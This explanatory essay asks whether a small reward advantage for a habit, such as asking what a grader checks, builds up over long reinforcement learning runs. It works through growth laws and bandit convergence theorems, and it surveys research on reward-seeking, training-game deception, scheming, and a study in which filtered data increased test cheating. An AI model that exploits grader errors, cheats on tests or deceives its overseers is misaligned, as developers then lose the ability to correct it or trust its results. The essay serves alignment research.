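# Does weak selection pressure build up over long reinforcement learning runs?

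## What is a weak selection pressure, and why does its build-up matter?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program changes the model slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply it to language models after pretraining, when a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. It is a large part of how they make "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length before answering, and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

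Reinforcement learning acts as a kind of selection because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common and low-scoring behaviour rarer. When two ways of behaving earn almost the same score, the selection pressure between them is weak. Researchers trying to predict the motivations of future AI systems disagree about what a weak pressure does when training repeats it thousands or millions of times.

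### How an update works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to proving software correct, describes the simplest form of the procedure as sampling a rollout, scoring it with a single number (the reward), and changing the model so that successful rollouts become more probable.

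The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of a real run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pretrained model and used questions in mathematics, coding and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A set of fixed rules checked whether the final answer was correct, or whether the code passed its tests, and gave a further reward for the right format. The training program then turned each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the other answers to the same question:

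advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and, ignoring format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Scoring each answer against the others in its group in this way is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

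Finally, the update adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. Tokens in answers with a positive advantage become slightly more likely in their context, and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become slightly less likely. DeepSeek carried out 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions and 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. (DeepSeek calls each update a "training step", but in other work a step may contain several updates.) Over the run, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

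### From rewarded answers to stronger habits

DeepSeek's rules scored the answer and the format, but did not directly reward the content of the reasoning. Even so, the model wrote longer and longer working, went back over its steps more often and tried alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" jumped.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, because the reward is for the response as a whole. A correct answer therefore makes every token before it more likely, including the useless ones. Over many rollouts, useless tokens appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in their likelihood roughly cancel. A habit that appears more often in successes becomes more likely overall. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the same point by calling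 reward a "cognition-updater". If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in the can, the press strengthens whatever heuristics led to that action.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* shows that training can strengthen a habit of cheating even when every example has an honest outcome. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, along with a prompt urging it to pass the tests even by cheating. They kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on those solutions with the urging prompt removed. The model then cheated more often than before. The final code in the training data was honest, but 32% of the reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests, and training strengthened that intention too. The model learned by imitating 146 filtered examples, which is simpler than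 reinforcement learning. The effect also depended on the starting model, since the same data reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which cheated a great deal before training.

A commenter on that work cautioned that when a line of reasoning leads to a right answer, the update encourages that reasoning through whatever change to the weights most easily makes its tokens more likely. The computation this strengthens may not be the one that first produced those tokens. In any study of selection pressure, it is therefore safer to draw conclusions about a visible habit than about a hidden motivation behind it.

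### A habit worth one point in a hundred

The following invented example is used throughout. A company trains a model to write code, and an automatic grader runs hidden tests on each program, giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In some rollouts, the model's reasoning includes the question "what will the grader check?" Occasionally this leads the model to consider an edge case that the tests cover. Rollouts with this habit earn 0.81 on average, and rollouts without it earn 0.80.

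The *propensity* is the probability that a rollout shows the habit, which starts at 5% in this example. The *reward gap* is the average reward of rollouts with the habit minus the average reward of rollouts without it, here 0.01. This gap measures only a correlation, so a habit that appeared mostly on easy problems would show a gap even if it didn't help. Comparing answers to the same question removes much of this effect. In this example, the habit does raise reward.

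The gap is small compared with the random variation between individual attempts. With about 80% of programs passing, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.4, so a pass has an advantage of about +0.5 and a failure about −2. Rollouts with the habit pass 81% of the time, so their average advantage is 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 2 = +0.025, compared with zero for rollouts without it. Individual updates therefore push the habit up and down irregularly, with a small upward drift on average. In a batch of DeepSeek's size, about 26 of the 512 rollouts would show the habit, and it would produce one additional pass roughly every four updates. A selection pressure is weak when the average difference is real but far smaller than the variation around it.

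Careful human programmers also wonder what the tests cover, so the habit isn't sinister in itself. It matters because it could be the start of something broader called reward-seeking, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can earn a lot of reward without doing this if it has simply learned to write good code.

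### Three predictions

What happens to the habit if training goes on for a very long time? There are three main positions.

- The small gap accumulates. Each update favours the habit a little, and given enough updates the habit dominates.
- The gap closes. As the model improves, it passes nearly every test with or without the habit, and nothing remains to select on.
- The gap never gets the chance to accumulate. Chance swamps it, or some feature of the training method holds the habit down.

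Højmark and colleagues, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, lean towards the view that weak selection pressure builds up. They argue that tracking the grader's preferences is a general strategy that increases reward in many environments, so they expect continued training to make models more likely to discover it and rely on it.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay from March 2026, makes the case for a closing gap. It accepts that a pattern that correlates with high reward will tend to grow, but argues that reward-seeking need not develop even in infinitely long runs. In the extreme case, a model could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and never represent reward at all. The essay's equations allow a model to reach a perfect score with or without reward-seeking reasoning. Once all the answers to a question earn the same reward, GRPO's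 advantages are zero and that question contributes no reward-driven update.

As for chance, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the extra reasoning that a scheming model would have to do in a footnote to *Scheming AIs* (2023), his report on deceptive AI. He allows that this small cost might end up "in the noise" relative to everything else that shapes the result. The same could be true of a small benefit.

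The disagreement matters in practice because companies keep lengthening their reinforcement learning runs, and researchers have to use evidence from a run of ten thousand updates to predict what happens in runs many times longer. If small reward gaps accumulate, then a habit that shows up in 5% of rollouts today is an early warning, and so is any slight reward advantage that a tester can measure. Otherwise, the model's behavior may already be close to where it will end up.

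This build-up matters especially for a model's motivations. The motivation developers want, such as following instructions, rarely earns the highest reward, because graders make mistakes and a model can sometimes score better by exploiting them. The difference in reward may be small. But if the model becomes reward-seeking as a result, training can't easily correct it because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates its grader gets high reward, which leaves nothing to penalize.

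The difference would show up later, when the models are in use. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research compares two models that cheat on tests, one with a coherent desire for reward and one with a bundle of narrow habits that happened to be rewarded during training. As capabilities grow, Mallen expects the first to find new and creative ways to get what it wants, but thinks the second is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that pursue reward, or their own selection, as safer in many ways than models that scheme for long-term power, but argues that they would still pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they became far more capable than people.

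### Selection and starting tendencies

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Mallen and his colleague Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025. They define a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the model that influences its actions. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the model would act differently without it, and a pattern is selected when its influence increases.

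The central idea is that patterns gain influence by causing their own selection. How strongly training selects for a pattern depends on which actions the pattern leads to and how much those actions increase its later influence, in the simplest case by raising reward. For example, the grader-checking habit leads to slightly better programs, which earn slightly more reward, and the update strengthens what came before the reward, including the habit.

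Selection by behaviour cannot distinguish between motivations that produce the same behaviour, and quite different motivations can do so. A model motivated by reward will earn high reward, and so will a model that seeks long-term power and treats good performance as the way to reach deployment. A patchwork of narrow drives, each suited to one kind of task, can do equally well if training never includes a situation that the patchwork fails to cover.

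The model therefore has a second component, the tendencies present when training begins. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the model to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends on the prior probability as well as the evidence. Pretraining makes some patterns common and others extremely rare, and the structure of neural networks may favour simple or fast computations. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current AI models finish training without learning certain kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because that cheating never occurred during training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore at the start.

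How long the starting tendencies last is central to this question. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable AIs will not have the behaviour that would earn the most reward, because training "won't have … optimized [it] arbitrarily hard". They add in a footnote that stronger selection eventually outweighs some starting tendencies, including those from pretraining, but leaves others in place. They also concede that their model would help little if each change depended strongly on earlier ones. For example, an AI caught cheating early on might never try that cheat again, even after a subtler version would have earned reward. In a later essay, Mallen points out a larger omission, which is that an AI's motivations may also change through its own reflection, or through something like culture among many AIs. Reward gaps in training measure neither.

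*On "slack" in training* (2023), a section of Carlsmith's report, uses "slack" to mean how much of this imperfection training tolerates. It contrasts a financial firm that instantly fires anyone whose profits slip with one whose staff drink martinis at lunch and need to make some money only some of the time. The less slack a training process has, the more reason there is to doubt that it would produce a model that earns less reward than it could. The coding model without its grader-checking habit, stuck at 0.80 when 0.81 is available, could survive only where there is slack. Carlsmith thinks developers can plausibly control the amount of slack, for example by training longer and on more data, which would make small gaps in reward matter more in longer runs. Even low slack would not separate two motivations that earn equal reward. If coins are the only gold things in training, a model that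 likes gold coins will score the same as one that likes anything gold. Carlsmith also warns that he has no good way to make the idea much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may turn out to be misleading.

A positive reward gap supports the claim that the next update will make the habit slightly more common, other things being equal and averaged over the randomness of sampling. Predicting the behaviour that training would produce if it continued without limit also requires that the gap stay positive as the model changes and that the small increases keep adding up. Someone can therefore believe that every update so far has favoured the grader-checking habit and still doubt that the habit will ever control the model's behaviour.

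## How fast would a small constant advantage take over?

The case for build-up is strongest when the reward gap never changes. Suppose that rollouts in which the coding model asks what the grader will check always earn 0.01 more reward than the rest, no matter how common the habit becomes or how good the model gets. How quickly the habit takes over then depends on its starting propensity p, the reward gap d, and the step size h, which sets how far each update moves the model.

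The calculation is simplest in log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the propensity. A propensity of 0.1% gives z = −6.91, 50% gives z = 0, and 99.9% gives z = +6.91. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, z can keep rising by equal amounts indefinitely.

### Two growth laws

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how a fitter type of organism spreads through a population. Applied to the habit, it means that every update multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^(h·d). In log-odds:

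**Replicator law:** z rises by h·d per update

With h = 1 and d = 0.01, the odds compound at about 1% each time, whether the habit is rare or common. The natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that measures step size by how much the model's behaviour changes, gives the same law. *Physics of RL* also compares its equations to replicator dynamics, with extra terms for learning and for transfer between tasks.

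The plain policy gradient measures a step by how much the model's adjustable numbers change. Treat z as the only such number. The model's average reward is the reward without the habit plus p·d, and the update moves z in proportion to how steeply that average climbs as z increases. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so:

**Plain-gradient law:** z rises by h·p(1 − p)·d per update

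The extra factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the habit appears in half of all rollouts and about 0.001 when it appears in one in a thousand. The model learns about the habit from rollouts that contain it, and hardly any do at the start.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) derives the same expression multiplied by 2. The model in that paper keeps a separate number for each of two actions, and an update raises one while lowering the other.

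### From one rollout in a thousand to half of them

Suppose h = 1, d = 0.01 and the starting propensity is 0.1%. Under the replicator law, z rises by 0.01 per update, so it takes about 690 updates to climb from −6.91 to 0.

Under the plain-gradient law the steps change size along the way, so the calculation needs an integral:

updates = (1 / (h·d)) × ∫ dz / (p(1 − p)), where 1 / (p(1 − p)) = e^(−z) + 2 + e^z

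Between z = −6.91 and z = 0, the first term contributes 998, the second 13.8 and the third 1.0. The total is about 1,013, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 101,000 updates. Nearly all of the total comes from e^(−z), which is large when the habit is rare. For a rare habit, the waiting time is therefore close to 1 / (h·d·p), where p is the starting propensity.

| Starting propensity | Reward gap | Updates to reach 50%, replicator law | Updates to reach 50%, plain-gradient law |
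|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 290 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 590 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 690 | 101,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1,380 | 203,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 920 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 1,840 | 2,000,000 |

Halving the gap doubles the takeover time under both laws, so even a very small positive gap eventually leads to takeover. This is the core of the argument for build-up. The effect of the starting propensity differs between the laws. Making the habit ten times rarer adds only about 230 updates under the replicator law, but makes the wait about ten times longer under the plain-gradient law.

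The plain-gradient law also makes the takeover look sudden. Starting from 0.1%, the habit needs about 50,000 updates to reach 0.2% and 90,000 to reach 1%, but it goes from 10% to 50% in the last 1,300. A tester who found the habit in 1% of rollouts after 90,000 updates might reasonably conclude that little was happening, even though it would reach 50% in about 11,000 more.

These counts are not forecasts, because h = 1 was chosen for convenience and only the product h·d affects the timing. With these values, in a run as long as DeepSeek's (10,400 updates), a habit that started at 5% would pass 50% under either law, while one that started at 0.1% would do so only under the replicator law.

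A real network follows neither curve exactly, because the habit's log-odds, z, depend on billions of weights rather than a single parameter. For a small plain-gradient step, the rise in z is the plain-gradient law multiplied by the sensitivity of z to those weights (the squared length of its gradient), which changes during training. Updates that reward different behaviour move the same weights and can raise or lower z. The optimizers used in practice also rescale the step for each weight, which changes the speed. The two laws are best treated as reference cases, one in which starting rare barely delays the takeover and one in which it delays it greatly.

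### What the convergence theorems prove

Mathematicians have studied the plain-gradient case closely in a setting called a multi-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, each with a fixed average reward. It keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does when it picks a token.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1 if the learner can follow the exact gradient, with no sampling error. After t updates, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²·t), where c is the best action's lowest probability during training. They also proved that once t is large enough, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best action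 and the runner-up. Progress under the plain-gradient law is similarly slow near the end. In the example above, the habit needs another 90,000 updates to go from 99% to 99.9%.

Depending on the constant c, learning can take a very long time. In one of their examples, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst has a starting probability of 94%. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the learner is close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two starting probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000. In the slow case, both good actions beat the average at first, but the second-best is five times as common, so its score rises faster. By the time the second-best action dominates, the best action is rarer than it was at the start and earns only 0.1 more.

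A smaller gap between the best and second-best rewards makes this trap worse. Mei and colleagues show that, with three actions, the best action's probability is certain to keep growing once its ratio to the worst action's probability exceeds a threshold. With the rewards above, the threshold is 4. If the second-best action earned 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would be 44.5. A rare motivation with a slight edge over a common, nearly equal rival is in this position, which the two-way calculation leaves out.

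Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the learner still converges to the best action with probability 1 when it samples one action at a time and sees noisy rewards. The noise in the updates shrinks as progress slows, and no action's probability falls faster than about 1/t after t updates, so the learner never stops trying any of them. The proof requires a small enough learning rate and no two actions with equal average rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025), from the same group, extends the result to any constant learning rate.

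An action with a small constant advantage can win eventually but stay behind for the whole of any practical run. Lattimore analyses two nearly equal good actions among many bad ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, the policy gradient "picks a winner" between the two at random while it is eliminating the bad ones. If the slightly worse action comes out ahead, the better one has to recover from a very low probability. With only two actions, a learning rate just below the gap in their average rewards is enough to avoid serious losses, but with many actions it may have to be about the square of the gap. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for separate updates rather than continuous time, and calls the learning rate requirement "disappointing".

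For a gap of 0.01, the limit is roughly 0.01 per rollout with two actions and 0.0001 with many, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The worked example's h = 1, spread over a batch of 512 rollouts, is about 0.002 per rollout, which is well below the two-action limit but about twenty times the many-action limit. Whether the example's steady climb is realistic therefore depends partly on how many other habits are competing at the same time.

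Several assumptions behind these theorems fail for large networks:

- **Separate scores.** The basic theorems give each action its own score, a setting Mei and colleagues call "clearly limiting" in their 2020 paper. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) lets actions share parameters in a simple linear way, and even there convergence depends on conditions on the features that describe the actions. No comparable guarantee covers a language model.
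- **Fixed rewards.** An action in a bandit always has the same average reward. The value of a habit in a language model depends on what else the model can do, which training is changing.
- **Complete coverage.** For problems with many situations, the 2020 proof requires every situation to have some chance of being the starting point. Mei and colleagues construct a case without this property in which training settles permanently on a worse policy, because a situation that never comes up produces no gradient.

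Under the theorems, an action must be the best one available to take over, and beating the current favourite is not enough. If rollouts with the grader-checking habit earn 0.81 and some other approach earns 0.82, the habit may spread for a while, but its probability goes to zero in the limit. To conclude that reward-seeking takes over, one has to show that nothing else the model could learn earns more reward.

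### Who argues that long training favours the better-rewarded motivation?

The best-known version comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of task, largely with human feedback. Human graders have biases and blind spots, so the model would sometimes score higher by telling them what they want to hear. Cotra expects it to end up "playing the training game", knowingly doing whatever scores well even when that goes against what the developers want. She calls it "dangerous and brittle" to bet that training will favour good behaviour that "predictably and consistently gets less reward than a salient alternative".

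Cotra's argument assumes a significant reward gap, although it is often read as an argument about weak pressure. In an appendix, she considers whether honesty might win because it is simpler or more natural for a network to learn. She grants that this could happen if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but rejects the idea because she expects honesty to earn significantly less. She also doubts that moral lessons learned early in training would survive "consistent and significant rewards for deception". Her argument therefore gives limited support to the claim that a gap of one point in a hundred would be enough for deception to win.

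Another part of her essay is closer to the weak case. She argues that if manipulation is rewarded in even a few situations, the best overall strategy is to stay on the lookout for them. If one task in a hundred has a grading error worth a whole point, the average gap is 0.01. The pressure is then weak on average but strong in the tasks that have the error.

Kokotajlo (2025) makes the claim about long runs more explicitly in *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He considers what goals a fictional system called Agent-3 would have, and concludes that a long enough run should leave it with reinforcement as its goal, because trying to get reinforced is arguably the most reinforced strategy. If the system wanted anything else, it would sometimes score lower than it could, and training would change it until it no longer did.

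Kokotajlo then lists reasons to doubt this. Training has a finite number of steps, and the revealing situations might be so rare that the long-run trend never matters. They might not occur if the grading is accurate enough, or if some simpler goal matches reward perfectly during training. He adds that most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement, though drug addicts perhaps come closest.

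Of the forecasters behind the document, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that reinforcement would feature prominently among the system's goals, Eli Lifland gave 20% and Thomas Larsen gave 5%. All three gave at least 50% to goals that merely correlate with reward, such as acquiring knowledge or resources, and the published scenario used goals of that kind. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving even that outcome only about 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goals are hard to predict.

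The most recent version makes a narrower claim, about a way of reasoning that could serve many different motives. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run. After seeing it increase during the training of OpenAI's o3 model, they suggest that it may be broadly useful for getting high reward, and that reinforcement learning with a lot of computing power "might convergently select for metagaming".

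### The premise they share

All of these arguments assume that the reward gap keeps favouring the same pattern. If the gap varies, growth under the growth laws depends on its running total across updates. With h = 1, a habit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts reaches half of them when the total is 6.9 under the replicator law, or 1,013 under the plain-gradient law. Any update in which the habit lowers reward subtracts from the total, and if the gap shrinks as the model improves, the total may never get that high.

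A small advantage builds up only if it keeps favoring the same pattern. Suppose the grader-checking question earns an extra 0.01 for 500 updates because the tests cover odd edge cases. The company then replaces its tests, and for the next 500 updates the advantage goes to a different habit, guessing how long the program may run. If each habit starts at 0.1% of rollouts and accumulates 5 points, the replicator law brings it to about 13%. If training instead strengthened a single motivation behind both habits, such as wanting to find out what the grader rewards, that motivation would accumulate all 10 points and reach about 96%.

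## Does the pressure fade as the model gets better at its tasks?

A habit that raises the pass rate does so by preventing failures, so its reward gap can't be larger than the failure rate of rollouts without it. At the start of the worked example, 20% of the coding model's programs fail when it doesn't ask what the grader will check. The habit of asking prevents one in twenty of those failures, so the gap is 0.01. If the model's programming skill improves until only 1% of its programs fail without the habit, and the habit still prevents one in twenty of those failures, the gap falls to 0.0005. When the model passes every test with or without the habit, the gap is zero.

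The main objection to build-up is that this gap closes. But a shrinking gap still adds a little at every update, and the total can be large or very small, depending on how quickly those additions shrink.

### Does the running total level off?

Under the replicator law, the running total of the reward gaps determines how far the habit spreads:

total rise in log-odds = h × (sum of the reward gaps over all updates)

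The habit eventually takes over if the sum keeps growing, even though the gap shrinks towards zero. If the sum approaches a limit instead, the habit stops spreading at some level, however long training continues.

Two invented cases show the difference between fast and slow fading. In both, h = 1, the habit starts at 0.1% of rollouts, and the gap starts at 0.01. After t updates, the gap is 0.01 × e^(−t/200) with fast fading and 0.01 / (1 + t/200) with slow fading.

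| Updates | Propensity with fast fading | Propensity with slow fading |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.35% | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 99.6% |

With fast fading, the gaps add up to about 0.01 × 200 = 2. This raises the habit's log-odds from −6.91 to −4.91, so its propensity levels off at 0.7%. With slow fading, the total is 2 × ln(1 + t/200), which reaches 7.9 after 10,000 updates and keeps growing without limit. The propensity passes 50% after about 6,100 updates, compared with 690 when the gap is constant.

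Early on, the two runs look so alike that a tester would need well over 100,000 rollouts from each to reliably distinguish 0.35% from 0.40%. Measuring the gap late in training can also mislead. After 10,000 updates of slow fading, the gap is only 0.0002, so a developer who measured it then would see almost no pressure on a habit that already appears in most rollouts.

The total pressure grows without limit if the gap shrinks no faster than 1/t, but levels off if the gap shrinks as 1/t². For example, a gap of 0.01 / (1 + t/200)² also adds up to 2, which leaves the habit at 0.7%.

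A rare habit spreads much more slowly under the plain-gradient law, because the running total has to reach 1,013 rather than 6.9 before the habit appears in half of rollouts. After 10,000 updates, the habit would go from 0.1% of rollouts to 0.1002% with fast fading and 0.1008% with slow fading. The slow-fading total has no limit, but it grows too slowly to reach 1,013 in any possible run.

### How quickly do gaps shrink in practice?

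On a single task, the natural guess is that the pressure fades quickly. If each update cuts the odds of failure by a fixed percentage, failures shrink exponentially toward zero, and so does the habit's gap.

A training run contains thousands of tasks, though, and the model masters some much sooner than others. Suppose the gap starts at 0.01 on every task and fades exponentially, at a rate that differs from task to task. The easy tasks soon stop contributing, and the hard ones keep the average up. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/200 per update, the gap hardly fades at all on a few tasks, and the average gap after t updates is exactly 0.01 / (1 + t/200), which is the slow-fading case. The pressure can therefore vanish quickly from most tasks and still build up over the run, provided that what the model learns on the hard tasks also makes the habit more common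 on the others.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked this unevenness over a long run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model, for 20 passes through a set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The combined weight of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. But the average success rate on the training problems rose only from 68.7% to 77.1% over the last 15 passes, so more than a fifth of rollouts still failed at the end.

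If the grader-checking habit had prevented one failure in twenty in such a run, its gap would have been about 0.016 after the fifth pass and 0.011 after the twentieth. Most of the gap would therefore have lasted through these later passes, which Chen and colleagues call overtraining because accuracy on separate test problems had stopped improving.

Other runs don't reach a ceiling. In *PRISM* (2026), which studies how an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning affects the result, many coding and mathematics scores were still rising after hundreds of steps. Mei and colleagues prove that, under the plain policy gradient, the shortfall from the best possible reward lies between two multiples of 1/t. This rate is right on the dividing line, although a rare habit under the plain-gradient law would need that far larger total.

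### When every answer scores the same

In GRPO, a question does not contribute to the reward-driven update when all its answers score the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that this happens because every answer is right, which is p^16 for 16 answers and a pass rate of p. That chance is about 3% at a pass rate of 80%, 44% at 95%, 85% at 99% and 98% at 99.9%.

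*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of questions for which every sampled answer was correct kept rising during training. Those questions contributed nothing to the updates, so each batch had fewer useful questions and the updates became smaller and noisier.

A reward curve can also flatten because training has collapsed. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes collapse from saturation. In a collapsed run, the answers within each group become identical early in training, and the training signal disappears before the model has learned much. In a saturated run, according to the guide, answers within groups still vary, but the average reward is close to its maximum. Selection for a weak habit would stop in both cases, but only in the saturated run has the model learned to manage without the habit.

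A model may still learn from tasks it appears to have solved. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised the smaller model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 and the larger model's from 35.8 to 38.7. The larger model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 13.1 to 27.4, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell. One likely reason for the gains is that a model can solve a problem eight times out of eight and still sometimes fail it. A problem with a true pass rate of 95% produces eight correct answers out of eight about two times in three, and the model can learn from the occasional failures.

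Yang and colleagues then replaced two of the eight answers with wrong ones that they had told the model to write, and the averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2. They also tried adding two or three imaginary zero scores to each group, which gives every correct answer the same positive advantage. This helped the smaller model somewhat, but the larger one did worse than with ordinary GRPO. Reinforcing all correct answers equally worked less well than comparing them with wrong ones.

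Restoring a signal on solved tasks does not necessarily restore the pressure towards a particular habit. The model writes the wrong answers because it is instructed to, so the signal comes from the difference between right and wrong mathematics. Whether the model thought about its grader would not affect which answers score zero.

### The first useful feature can remove the need for others

The pressure can fade abruptly, as it did in a preference-training run in *CantoneseLLM v2*. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models to reason in Cantonese, with one stage of direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This differs from reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts, but here too the pressure weakens once the model clearly separates the good response from the bad.

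The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, separated every pair in its training batches by step 50 of 724. Its accuracy on pairs held back for checking was 98.5% at step 100, and the remaining 86% of the run added only 0.7 percentage points. Its gradient, which measures how strongly the data affect the weights, fell to zero at some steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most steps in the run carried no information.

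The larger model had 30 billion parameters. Its accuracy settled at 92.6%, and its gradient stayed steady to the end. The main difference was in the data. In 88.1% of the smaller model's pairs, one response contained written reasoning and the other did not, compared with only 1.3% of the larger model's pairs. The smaller model could tell nearly all its pairs apart by one obvious feature, and once it had learned to do so, little gradient was left for learning finer differences in quality.

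Researchers had described this mechanism years earlier under the name gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which learning common features first slows a network's learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory further and demonstrated the effect in a small network trained to sort points on a plane into two classes by their horizontal and vertical positions. When the classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learned to use both positions. When the experimenters moved the points just enough to leave a narrow horizontal gap, it learned to use only the horizontal position. Training for longer did not change this, nor did weight decay, a different optimizer or a different architecture.

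This happens because each example changes the network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong or is unsure. If the network learns a feature early that lets it answer an example correctly and confidently, it stops learning other features from that example. *Gradient Starvation* proves a version of this for a simplified network with two linked features, showing that making the stronger feature stronger reduces how much the trained network responds to the weaker one.

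These results come from supervised learning, in which the model learns from fixed examples with known answers, but the coding model's situation is closely parallel. Programming skill helps on nearly every task, while asking what the grader will check helps only occasionally. If the model learns to program first, that skill prevents most of the failures that would have strengthened the habit of asking about the grader. A later section models in more detail which is learned first. But if the model learns early on to guess what the tests expect and write code to match, the tests pass, the failures that would have taught it to program properly never occur, and the fading pressure helps preserve the reward-seeking habit.

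### Developers can renew the gap

Companies have little reason to spend computing power on tasks that teach the model nothing. *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling to filter out such tasks. The training program generates answers to more questions than it needs, discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. Adding this step to the rest of the method raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

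Dynamic sampling can keep the gap nearly constant as the model improves. Suppose the coding model passes 99% of the time on some set of tasks and the habit still prevents one failure in twenty. Without filtering, the gap is 0.0005. With groups of 16, the program discards the 85% of groups in which every answer is right. Each group it keeps contains at least one failure, so at least one in sixteen of the remaining rollouts fails, and the gap among them is about 0.003. The gap stays close to 0.003 however rare failures become, because the program keeps sampling until it finds groups that contain them. With h = 1, a habit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts would reach half of them in about 2,300 updates.

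The cost of each update rises instead. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many answers a program must sample, on average, before it has at least one success and one failure on the same question:

expected samples = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This comes to about 5 at a pass rate of 80%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. According to the same work, reports of dynamic sampling usually count only the steps in which the model learns, while the number of sampling steps may be, for example, five times as large. Step counts from two runs are therefore comparable only if both count the same kind of step.

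At some point, bringing in harder tasks is cheaper than continuing with the old ones. Suppose the company replaces its tasks every 1,000 updates, and each new set restores the gap to 0.01, after which it fades quickly as before. Each set adds about 2 to the log-odds of the habit. Even though the pressure fades each time, the habit rises from 0.1% to 0.7% with the first set, 5% with the second, 28% with the third and 74% with the fourth.

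This works only if the habit still helps on the new tasks. Asking what the grader will check might still help, but a trick that fits one test suite would not.

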